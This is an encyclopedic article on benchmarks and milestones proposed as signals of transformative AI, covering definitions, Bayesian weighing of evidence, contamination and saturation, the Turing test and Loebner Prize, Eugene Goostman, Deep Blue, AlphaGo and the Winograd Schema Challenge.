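# Benchmarks proposed as signals of transformative AI, and why they were overtaken

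## What a signal of transformative AI has to show

Since 1950, researchers, philosophers and forecasters have proposed achievements as evidence that machines rivaling human intelligence had arrived or were close. The best known is the Turing test, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation. Other proposals include beating a chess champion, writing a poem that passes for human work and solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Machines have now done most of these things, often without the consequences the proposers expected.

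Some of the proposals are benchmarks, meaning tests with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems with each other or with people. Others are milestones, meaning single achievements that either have or have not happened, such as winning a gold medal in mathematics. A benchmark or milestone becomes a signal when someone takes it as evidence that a much larger change is near. People describe that change either by what AI does to society or by what AI can do.

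### Transformative AI and AGI

Transformative AI is the term for the effect on society. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced it for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy and defined it, roughly, as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, under which any of three developments would count:

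- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that later drives such a transition.
- They could perform, at roughly human cost, the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of world wages.
- A technology that is itself a form of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become advanced enough to drive the transition.

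The items on science and on jobs describe abilities. Karnofsky thought that systems with these abilities would quite likely have the effects described in the other version of the definition, but he granted that neither version strictly implies the other.

According to *Defining Unpacking Transformative AI*, some writers set a lower threshold, using "transformative AI" for changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine. Open Philanthropy later published a note clarifying that it meant something far larger than what people usually call a "4th industrial revolution."

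Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997, and Shane Legg independently coined it again in 2001 (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*). It has never had an agreed threshold. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at most economically valuable work. A group led by Dan Hendrycks instead scores systems on ten domains of human cognition, and gave OpenAI's GPT-4 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, observes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while today's systems still lack essential faculties by others.

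This looseness matters when people announce that AGI is here. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. Huang had already declared AGI achieved that spring. He was using a modest working definition, which R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports as an AI agent that creates an app briefly worth a billion dollars.

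Either AGI or transformative AI could exist without the other. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that older terms such as AGI focus concern mostly on systems that are humanlike or very general. Karnofsky wanted a term that would also cover a system that lacks many ordinary human abilities but reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A company could also keep AGI in its laboratory for legal or strategic reasons, and society might then change little for some time.

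This is why a test of ability can only be indirect evidence of transformative AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, separates three stages: a capability exists, then companies build it into widely used products, and then productivity, labor markets or security measurably change. The gaps between stages can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. The gaps may well be shorter for AI, since software spreads almost at once and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. But AI researchers still expect a gap. In a 2023 survey, their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and their median date for the full automation of labor, which also requires employers to put the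 machines to work, was 2116.

A test score is evidence only about the first of these stages, and only about the part of it that the test covers. Burnell and colleagues, who propose a battery of cognitive tests for measuring progress toward AGI, acknowledge this limit and recommend separate trials of systems in real workflows to predict economic impact.

### Four jobs for a benchmark

People use benchmarks for four different purposes, and much of the argument over particular results comes from confusing these purposes. ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in 2026, is an example because people used it for more than one of them within months. It consists of 135 game-like environments in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal.

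A benchmark is sufficient proof of AGI if only an AGI could pass it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent on the benchmark's standard setup and 99.9 percent on a setup that carried its reasoning over from one request to the next. But the foundation had cautioned that even a maximum score would not prove AGI, because the games test how efficiently a system learns new rules and leave out most other abilities.

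The foundation has treated the benchmark as a test that any AGI would have to pass. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* states, "We do not yet have AGI," and offers data from 458 human participants as evidence of the gap. On this reading, a system that fails is not AGI, but passing only removes one objection to calling it AGI. The condition does not carry over to transformative AI, because Karnofsky's science-accelerating system might be very bad at unfamiliar games.

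An early warning has to come before the event, with enough time left to act. In April 2026, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented ARC-AGI-3 as such a warning and compared it to a canary in a coal mine. The best models then scored below 1 percent. Astra scored 99.9 percent about five months later, which left little time for a legislature to act. People also misjudge warnings by expecting them to prove that AGI has arrived. The reply that Astra plainly isn't AGI rebuts the claim that its score is proof, but it doesn't discredit the score as a warning, which should come before AGI exists. Whether anybody would heed a warning is a separate dispute, which goes back to a 2017 argument that AGI would have no fire alarm.

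Last, a benchmark can be an agreed cue for action. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to set such cues in advance. Their examples are AI systems that complete multiweek software projects on their own and AI systems that substantially automate more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revisit any assumption that AGI is far off. Such a cue can be useful even if it is sometimes triggered when AGI is still far off, just as a school's rule of sending home any child with a temperature above 38 degrees is useful even though some of those children aren't contagious. The typical mistake is to postpone the review because the system that finished the project "isn't really AGI," even though the review never depended on its being AGI.

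### How far a result should move an estimate

A cue rests on agreement. For proofs, conditions and warnings the question is how strong the evidence is, and probability theory has a standard way to work that out. It takes three numbers: the probability that transformative AI is near, before anyone sees the result; the probability of the milestone if transformative AI is near; and the probability of the same milestone if it isn't, which one can call the false-alarm probability. Dividing the probability of the milestone if transformative AI is near by the false-alarm probability gives the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule then says:

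odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Karnofsky's lower estimate in 2016 for the probability of transformative AI within twenty years was 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. A milestone with a probability of 0.9 if transformative AI is near and 0.6 if it is not has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Reaching it would raise the odds to 1.5 to 9 and the probability to 1.5 / 10.5, or about 14 percent. If the 0.6 were 0.09 instead, the ratio would be 10, the odds would rise to 10 to 9, and the probability would rise to 10 / 19, or about 53 percent.

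Suppose transformative AI is near in 10 of 100 possible worlds, and nine of those 10 reach the milestone. If the false-alarm probability is 0.6, 54 of the other 90 worlds also reach it, so transformative AI is near in only nine of the 63 worlds where an observer sees the milestone. If the false-alarm probability is 0.09, about eight of the other 90 reach it, so transformative AI is near in slightly more than half of the worlds where an observer sees the milestone.

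The same arithmetic applies when a milestone fails to appear. In the weaker case, the probability that it doesn't appear is 0.1 if transformative AI is near and 0.4 if it isn't, so its absence lowers the estimate from 10 percent to about 3 percent. A milestone can therefore be poor proof and still be a fairly good necessary condition. Strict proof would require a false-alarm probability of zero, and a strict necessary condition would have to occur with probability 1 if transformative AI is near.

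Several weak signals can add up, mainly when they are independent. Two such milestones, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the estimate from 10 percent to 20 percent. If both depend on the same underlying skill, the second adds little, because a system that has reached one was already likely to reach the other.

All these figures are illustrations. Transformative AI has never arrived, so nobody can measure a false-alarm probability from past cases. People have to guess, and there is some reason to think they guess too low, because a person who finds a task hard to imagine without general intelligence will assume that a machine needs general intelligence to do it. Karnofsky noticed this when he talked to AI researchers about creativity in problem solving. They thought that producing ideas people would call creative is no longer a major challenge once a system has a good model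 of a problem and a way to evaluate solutions, even though such creativity had seemed mysterious and very human.

### Saturation, contamination and construct validity

Three terms from the study of measurement come up whenever researchers argue about what a score means.

A benchmark is saturated when top systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured how tightly the top five scores cluster and found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks. Saturation may mean that the models have mastered the task, or only that the test is too coarse to detect the remaining differences.

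Contamination is the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the problem to two students who both score 92 percent on an exam, one by reasoning and the other with prior access to the answer key. Nobody could tell from the score alone which student had reasoned.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found weaknesses in construct validity in almost all of them. For example, arithmetic problems taken from calculator-free exams use convenient numbers, so they reveal little about how a model handles larger ones.

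Contamination directly raises the probability of a false alarm, and the effect can be large. In an experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained a small open model on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six complete benchmarks. It averaged 53.3 percent on those benchmarks, against 42.5 percent for the same model trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. Training on 1.2 million ordinary examples gave 61.2 percent, so the leaked questions produced more than half the gain that came from 80 times as much ordinary data. Leaks also affect some questions more than others. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) notes that easy items circulate more widely than those that specialists write under controlled conditions. An aging benchmark may therefore end up with most of its useful information in a few hard questions.

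A low score can also understate a model's ability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a model that had solved open problems in mathematics but did badly on the benchmark's games. Its score tripled when OpenAI let it retain its earlier reasoning and compress long histories, so much of the original failure came from the setup. A critic who had cited the low score as evidence that the model failed a necessary condition for transformative AI would have been relying partly on a limitation of the test.

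### Three ways for a signal to be overtaken

Writers use "overtaken" in three senses, and a signal can be overtaken in one sense but not the others.

Sometimes machines reach a benchmark and the advance it was meant to signal doesn't follow. Chess is the standard example, since programs beat the best human players but could still only play chess. Such a result suggests that a false alarm was more likely than the benchmark's proposers had thought. How long to wait before drawing that conclusion is a matter of judgment. An observer who had given factory electrification ten years to show results would have wrongly dismissed it.

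Machines sometimes reach a milestone well before the forecast date. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave AI only a 30 percent chance of solving, by 2040, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous questions in mathematics. In September 2026, within days of the announcements that AGI Society examined, OpenAI published a proof for the one on the equations of fluid flow. An internal model produced the proof, and the company then used GPT-6 Astra to formalize and verify it. Reaching a milestone early shows that the forecasters misjudged the pace of progress, but it doesn't settle whether the milestone means what people thought it meant.

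People sometimes drop a criterion once a machine has met it. Musser describes this as an old habit of the field, in which researchers redrew the boundary between machine and human after chess, Go and chatbots to keep the two apart. Dropping a criterion can be reasonable if the way the machine succeeded shows that the task never needed general intelligence, but it can also be a way to avoid ever conceding the argument. Musser adds that the leading AI companies now try to erase the distinction instead.

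## Conversation and board games as the first signals, 1950 to 2016

Conversation and chess were the first two achievements that people seriously proposed as signs of machine intelligence. Both proposals date from the 1950s, when few electronic computers existed. Alan Turing, a British mathematician who worked with one at the University of Manchester, proposed the conversational test.

### Turing's imitation game

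Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, judged the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a question about a parlor game. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen man and woman and has to say which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

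Later in the paper, the machine's rival is a man, and people now call this game the Turing test. In a three-party test, the interrogator compares two partners, while in a two-party test, the interrogator talks to only one and decides whether it is a machine. Turing pointed out that teachers already used the two-party version with students, in oral examinations to find out whether a student understood a subject or had only memorized it.

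In Turing's imitation game, typing hides the machine's looks and voice, so the interrogator judges only its answers and may ask about anything. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet, a sum and a move in a chess endgame. The sample answer to the sum takes thirty seconds and is wrong by 100. Turing expected a machine to make such mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. The game therefore rewards a machine for imitating human weaknesses as well as strengths, and later contestants exploited this.

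Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, programmers would be able to make a computer with a billion binary digits of storage (about 125 megabytes) play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. Contest organizers later treated the corresponding 30 percent error rate as the pass mark, but Turing had offered it only as a guess about progress by 2000.

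In a 2004 introduction to Turing's paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland explains that the standard in Turing's replacement question is how often interrogators err in the game between the man and the woman. If they err 45 percent of the time in that game, a machine that deceives them 30 percent of the time falls short.

Copeland also points out that Turing was offering a criterion for intelligence, not a definition, though many believe otherwise. Turing granted that a machine might think so differently from a person that it would do badly in the game. He called this a very strong objection, but said it need not trouble anybody if a machine did play well. So he proposed passing as sufficient evidence of thinking, while failing would show little about whether a machine could think.

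Turing also made modest claims about what a pass would establish. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that on this view nobody could know that any other person thinks, and that people get around the difficulty with a "polite convention that everyone thinks." He thought a machine that could discuss its sonnet sensibly deserved the same courtesy. He did not claim that this would resolve the mystery of consciousness, or predict that a pass would transform the economy. He expected only that by 2000 educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object, and he hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields. Later readers added the idea that a pass would signal AGI, or even transformative AI.

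Even the modest claim has a well-known counterexample. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out in 1956 that a machine could in principle pass Turing's test by looking up every reply in a gigantic table of possible conversations, without doing anything that anyone would call thinking. Copeland answers that this objection works only against a definition, which has to hold in every imaginable world, whereas Turing needed his criterion to hold only in the actual world. The table could not exist in the actual world. An interrogator's first 60 keystrokes, using only 26 letters and a space bar, could form about 10^86 different messages, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. The machines that later deceived judges used much smaller stores of tricks, which were a more practical problem for the test than the table.

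### The Loebner Prize

For four decades, hardly anyone ran Turing's imitation game as a public contest. Then Hugh Loebner, who made theater equipment in New York, offered $100,000 for the first program to pass it, and the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies organized an annual competition. The first was held on November 8, 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston, which compared the format to a public chess match, with the conversations shown to the audience on large screens.

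The best account of that day is *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994), by a computer scientist who was one of the referees. Shieber reports that the organizers knew no program could pass an unrestricted test, so they added two rules to give the programs a chance. Each program or person would discuss a single topic of its own choosing, and the judges were to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile." The organizers recruited the ten judges through a newspaper advertisement, choosing people with no special knowledge of computers. Each judge ranked the conversation partners from least to most human and marked where the machines ended and the people began.

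Six programs took part. Equipment failures reduced the number of human participants from the planned four to two, and the length of each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven. On average the judges ranked both people above all six programs, but five of the ten judges classified the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, as human. Three judges mistook one of the people, a Shakespeare enthusiast named Cynthia Clay, for a computer, at least one of them because she seemed to know too much about Shakespeare.

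Weintraub's program worked largely by repeating the judge's sentences with the pronouns swapped. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA had done this in 1965, and Shieber reports that people who knew ELIZA could easily spot the trick. When a judge asked for a joke to lift the clouds after a long day, the program remarked on the weather and asked why the judge needed to tell it that. Its topic, "whimsical conversation," made the difference, because judges expected nonsense and so couldn't use it to identify the program. Shieber thought this loophole was so elegant that Weintraub deserved to win.

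The trick had a precedent in PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. In 1972 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and colleagues gave other psychiatrists transcripts of conversations with PARRY and with real paranoid patients. The psychiatrists did no better than chance at telling them apart, since real paranoid patients also change the subject and ignore questions. Weizenbaum parodied this work by announcing a model of a patient who never responds, and noted that it would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

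A program of this sort scored 50 percent in 1991, which would have passed the Turing test if the pass mark had been 30 percent. Weintraub advertised it as the first program to pass until Daniel Dennett, the philosopher who headed the prize committee, threatened to sue. The case shows that the 30 percent figure means little unless the interrogators are free to probe.

Shieber mainly objected that the restrictions destroyed the logic of the test. Turing had chosen open conversation because it can turn to any subject, and a program that handles a single topic under polite questioning has not shown that it could handle open conversation. The restrictions were also hard to apply. The referees debated whether a judge discussing Washington could ask about dogs, or about marmosets in the zoo, and whether a question about the politician Mario Cuomo's nickname, "Hamlet on the Hudson," counted as a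 question about Shakespeare.

Shieber also doubted that an annual prize could help a field so far from its goal. The Kremer Prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1959 and won in 1977, had worked because engineers already understood the science. He imagined a similar prize in 1492, awarded each year for the highest flight. The first winner has springs on his shoes, and the other competitors then build bigger springs. After 25 years the head of the committee announces that there has been little progress toward flight, although Leonardo da Vinci has meanwhile been studying anatomy and birds. Robert Epstein, the organizer, had said almost the same thing about conversation programs after the first contest.

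Loebner and later organizers changed the rules several times. They dropped the restriction to a single topic in 1995. *The Total Turing Test and the Loebner Prize* (Powers, 1998) describes three medals. The bronze, with $2,000, went each year to the best entry. The silver, with $25,000, was for passing a test in text, which meant deceiving half the judges, according to the International Herald Tribune (2001). The gold, with the original $100,000, also required the program to handle sound and images. Half the judges were now to be AI experts, who would recognize ELIZA's methods.

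Nobody ever won silver or gold in the Loebner Prize, which was last held in 2019. Newspapers still reported the bronze winner every year, although the prize's website explained that this was only the best of that year's entries, however good or bad it was. The absence of a silver medalist was more informative than the bronze awards, which should not change anyone's estimate of machine ability. Somebody wins bronze every year whether or not machines are close to human ability, so the award has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

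### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made a bet about the Turing test. Because $20,000 was at stake, they tried to write rules that a trick could not satisfy. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Kapor predicts that no computer will have passed the test by 2029, and Kurzweil predicts that one will. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

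*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules of the bet. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, for two hours apiece. Each trial therefore takes 24 hours of interviews, and a session has at least three trials. A committee with both sides represented picks the judges and the people. All four candidates may invent a life history, but it has to stay believable through two hours of questions instead of five minutes.

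The computer must meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must call it human. The judges also rank the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people. If the judges could not tell the machine from the people at all, it would be equally likely to finish in any of the four places, so apart from ties it would meet the second condition only half the time. To be confident of winning the bet in a single trial, Kurzweil therefore needs a machine that seems more human than most people do.

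Neither man has publicly conceded the bet, which runs until the end of 2029. On the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett (2020) asked *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and 525 forecasters together gave a pass an 85 percent chance. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that language models have since matched people in five-minute tests, which are too short to settle a bet on two-hour interviews.

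### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014, the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that a program called Eugene Goostman, which played a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine, had passed the test for the first time. This was the first pass to make headlines around the world.

The organizers, Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, had gone back to Turing's three-party design, in which a judge questions a machine and a person side by side. Their blog post *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* reports 150 tests at the Royal Society in London, with 30 judges, 30 hidden people and five programs, so each program met 30 judges. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Goostman fooled 10 of its 30 judges, or 33 percent, which Warwick measured against "Turing's 30% criterion." Turing had set no such criterion, as the man-and-woman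 game makes clear. In *Can machines think?*, their article about the transcripts, Warwick and Shah use "fooled" for judges who could not say for certain which partner was the machine, which seems to include judges who were merely unsure.

Suppose that 30 percent were the right mark. Ten judges out of 30 would still be weak evidence that Goostman had reached it, because another 30 judges might have given quite a different count. A standard way to express this is a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 such experiments. With p for the observed share, n for the number of judges and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, the Wilson formula gives the ends of the range:

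(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 10/30 and n = 30, the result is 19 to 51 percent, so the true rate could have been well below Turing's figure or as high as about 50 percent.

There were also five programs, and the announcement was about the best of them. If each program had a true rate of only 20 percent for fooling judges, each would have about a 6 percent chance of fooling ten or more, and the chance that at least one did so would be about 27 percent. Two years earlier, Goostman had fooled 29 percent of the judges at another contest, and that result was not treated as historic.

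More judges would have narrowed the interval, but they would not have fixed the problem with the persona. A judge detects a machine through odd answers, because an adult who speaks good English rarely gives them. A real child writing in a foreign language would be expected to give odd answers, so when the partner claims to be one, they are only weak evidence of a machine. In terms of Bayes' rule, the persona moves the likelihood ratio of each strange reply toward 1. The judge also sees only a few replies in five minutes. The NESS (2014), a society of skeptics in New England, made this complaint on its blog within days and said that the programmers had gamed the test by lowering the bar. PARRY's paranoia and Weintraub's whimsy had excused odd answers in the same way.

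AI researchers mostly rejected the claim. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reports the objections of Murray Shanahan, a professor there. Kurzweil, who stood to win his bet if a pass was genuine, posted a transcript of his own conversation with Goostman and found the program lacking. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. Social Science Space's *Hoopla Aside, Turing's Test Remains Unbeaten* (2014) quotes two of Goostman's own programmers calling the test "no more than a joke" that had little to do with whether machines can think.

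### Why chess seemed to need general intelligence

Chess has fixed rules, no luck and an undisputed result, so a program can't win by making excuses, as it could in a conversation test. Strong players also had a reputation for intelligence. In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity*, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon (1958) wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human thinking.

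Newell, Shaw and Simon reasoned that no computer could examine all of the roughly 10^120 possible games of chess. A program would have to concentrate on the few possibilities that matter, as people do, and the rules of thumb for choosing them seemed to be the essence of thought. They allowed that a machine might succeed by a method quite different from the one people use, but they saw no sign of one. In the same year Simon and Newell forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online list, notes that in 1968 the best programs still played well below master level.

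Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, took the slow progress as a clue. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he drew on research by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who found that masters do not look much further ahead than weaker players. They see the board differently, in meaningful groups of pieces, and bad moves hardly occur to them. Hofstadter doubted that anyone could separate this kind of perception from the rest of the mind. He therefore predicted that no program would beat everyone at chess and do nothing else. A program that strong would have general intelligence, and if someone proposed a game, it might answer that chess bored it and that it would rather talk about poetry. (He made a comparable prediction about composing music.)

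Simon and Newell predicted when a computer would become chess champion, so a late champion refutes their forecast. Hofstadter predicted that a program able to become champion would also have general intelligence. In terms of Bayes' rule, he put the probability of a false alarm, meaning a champion without general intelligence, close to zero, and a single such champion would show that he was wrong.

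### Deep Blue

IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, lost its first match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 4 to 2 in February 1996. IBM improved it, and in May 1997 it won the rematch by 3½ to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. The win came 29 years after Simon and Newell's deadline for a computer chess champion.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov by search. From the position on the board, it tried every legal move, then every reply, and so on to a set depth. It scored each final position on the pieces left, the safety of the kings and thousands of other features that engineers and grandmasters had chosen. It then worked backward from those scores, assuming that it would pick the highest-scoring move at each of its turns and that Kasparov would pick the lowest-scoring move at each of his, and played the move that came out with the highest score.

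A full search of this kind is hopeless even for a fast machine. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking 12 moves ahead (six for each side) means examining 35^12, or about 3.4 × 10^18, positions. *Deep Blue* (2002), by the computer's builders Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, reports that the computer examined about 126 million positions a second in the 1997 match. At that speed, choosing one move would take about 850 years.

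The remedy is alpha-beta pruning. Once the program finds a reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies to that move. If it examines the best moves first, it needs to search only about 2 × 35^6 positions, or 3.7 billion, and can finish in half a minute. Deep Blue never ordered moves perfectly, and it searched forcing lines much deeper, but this is roughly how a search that seemed impossible in 1958 became fast enough for tournament play. Newell, Shaw and Simon were right that a program must ignore most possibilities, but they had not expected that it could do so mechanically and still examine billions of positions per move, compared with perhaps a few hundred for a grandmaster.

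Hofstadter changed his mind before the second match. After Deep Blue won a single game in 1996, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but believed chess could be played without deep thinking, just as it is possible to fly without flapping wings. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, used the same comparison in the same newspaper a year later and drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings.

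During his 1997 match against Deep Blue, Kasparov thought he saw signs of a deeper intelligence in some of the computer's moves, and he suspected that people were helping it. In 2010 he wrote that Deep Blue had been intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is.

Deep Blue could not hold a conversation or play another game. Anyone who accepted Hofstadter's prediction would have had to conclude in May 1997 that general intelligence had arrived. Hardly anyone did, and most observers concluded instead that chess had been a poor test of it.

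### AlphaGo

Attention moved to Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. Two months after Kasparov's defeat, the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a Go enthusiast, told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go. A Go position offers about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess. Even with perfect pruning, a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need about 45 days to look 12 moves ahead. It would also have trouble scoring the positions it reached, because Go has no pieces of different value to count, and experts often judge a position by a feeling they can't explain.

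The company DeepMind solved both problems with neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, David Silver, Aja Huang and colleagues (2016) describe how they trained their program, AlphaGo. They first trained a network to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, and it was correct 57 percent of the time. An improved version then played against earlier copies of itself and learned from the results. They used its games to train another network to estimate which side would win from any position.

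In play, AlphaGo used the networks to guide a search. It ran through many possible continuations, and at every step of each one it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P / (1 + N)

Here Q is how well the move has turned out so far in the search, P is the probability the move-predicting network gives it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The published formula has one more factor, which grows with the total number of tries. At first the search follows the moves a strong player would consider. As N grows, the second term shrinks and results count for more. At the end of each continuation, AlphaGo averaged the other network's estimate with the outcome of a quick simulated game. When its time ran out, it played the move it had tried most often.

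AlphaGo's method was much closer than Deep Blue's to the selective search, guided by judgment, that Newell, Shaw and Simon had imagined. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. But its judgment came from training rather than from rules that people had written down.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5 to 0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players in the world, 4 to 1. In the second game it played a move that, by its own estimate, a human would choose only once in 10,000 times. Commentators first thought the move was a mistake but later admired it. Silver and colleagues noted that experts had believed such strength was at least a decade away, whereas the chess milestone had come three decades later than predicted.

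Observers saw more significance in this win than in Deep Blue's. Within days, South Korea's government announced a fund of about a trillion won, or $860 million, for AI research. Unlike Deep Blue's chess chips, the methods also carried over to other problems, and in 2017 DeepMind showed that a single successor program could teach itself chess, shogi and Go. But the program that beat Lee Sedol could only play Go, and researchers warned against overinterpreting the match. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, wrote that machines still could not learn about the world mainly by observing it, as people and animals do, and that nobody yet knew how to make them do so.

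AlphaGo was modest evidence that AGI was nearer and stronger evidence that learning methods were improving quickly. An observer who asked only whether the winning program had general intelligence would have reached the same answer for both games and missed the difference between them.

### The AI effect

The "AI effect" is the tendency of people to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The phrase has no well-documented origin, but Turing described something close to it in 1950, decades before the victories in chess and Go. People kept telling him that a machine could never do some particular thing, and he found that explaining how a machine could do it made little impression on them. They felt that the method, which had to be mechanical, was "really rather base."

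The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Hofstadter quoted it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet," but Tesler later said he had been defining intelligence, as whatever machines haven't done yet. In the same year, Pamela McCorduck's history of the field, *Machines Who Think*, described a chorus of critics who said of each new program that it wasn't thinking.

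Deep Blue's win in 1997 gave some people a better reason than others to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence. Hofstadter had a specific theory of why chess required general intelligence, and he acknowledged that Deep Blue had refuted it. People who had never explained why chess mattered, and then decided after 1997 that it never had, learned much less from the result.

The effect can also hide how useful a technology has become. TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil's 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today* recalls an interview in which Kurzweil complained that every area of AI stops being AI once engineers master it, like a magic trick after someone explains it. His example was machine vision, which he said was already a $300 million business that people didn't consider AI.

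## Tests proposed to replace the Turing test, 2005 to 2020

PARRY, Weintraub's program and Eugene Goostman all fooled judges by giving them a reason to excuse strange answers. Critics of the Turing test therefore looked for tests in which such excuses would not help. Some proposed practical tasks. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson suggested testing machines on the jobs people do for a living, and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, talked about a machine making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Others still tested language but replaced open conversation with questions that have one right answer.

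### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the best-known test with fixed answers, the Winograd Schema Challenge, in 2010. It is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 doctoral thesis contains the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated," they take it to mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers must be relying on what they know about councils and protests.

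A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two, where the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. Levesque's own first example was "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." The machine has to identify which object is too large. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random, so guessing scores about 50 percent. People score around 95 percent.

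*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains why this design seemed to make word statistics useless. A program that always chooses the noun nearest the pronoun will choose the suitcase in both versions of the trophy sentence and be right in only one. Any other rule that ignores the changed word fails in the same way. Two of the paper's authors, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had developed the challenge with Levesque.

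The changed word itself could still give clues, and Levesque's rules excluded the obvious ones. They ruled out a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, since pills can't be pregnant. They also ruled out one about a racecar that passes a school bus because "it" was going fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. "Large" has no such link to trophies. To answer correctly, a program seemed to need to know that an object won't go into a container if the object is too big or the container too small. Other schemas required knowledge of feelings and obligations, such as who is hurt and who is ungrateful when a man forgets that a friend paid for his education.

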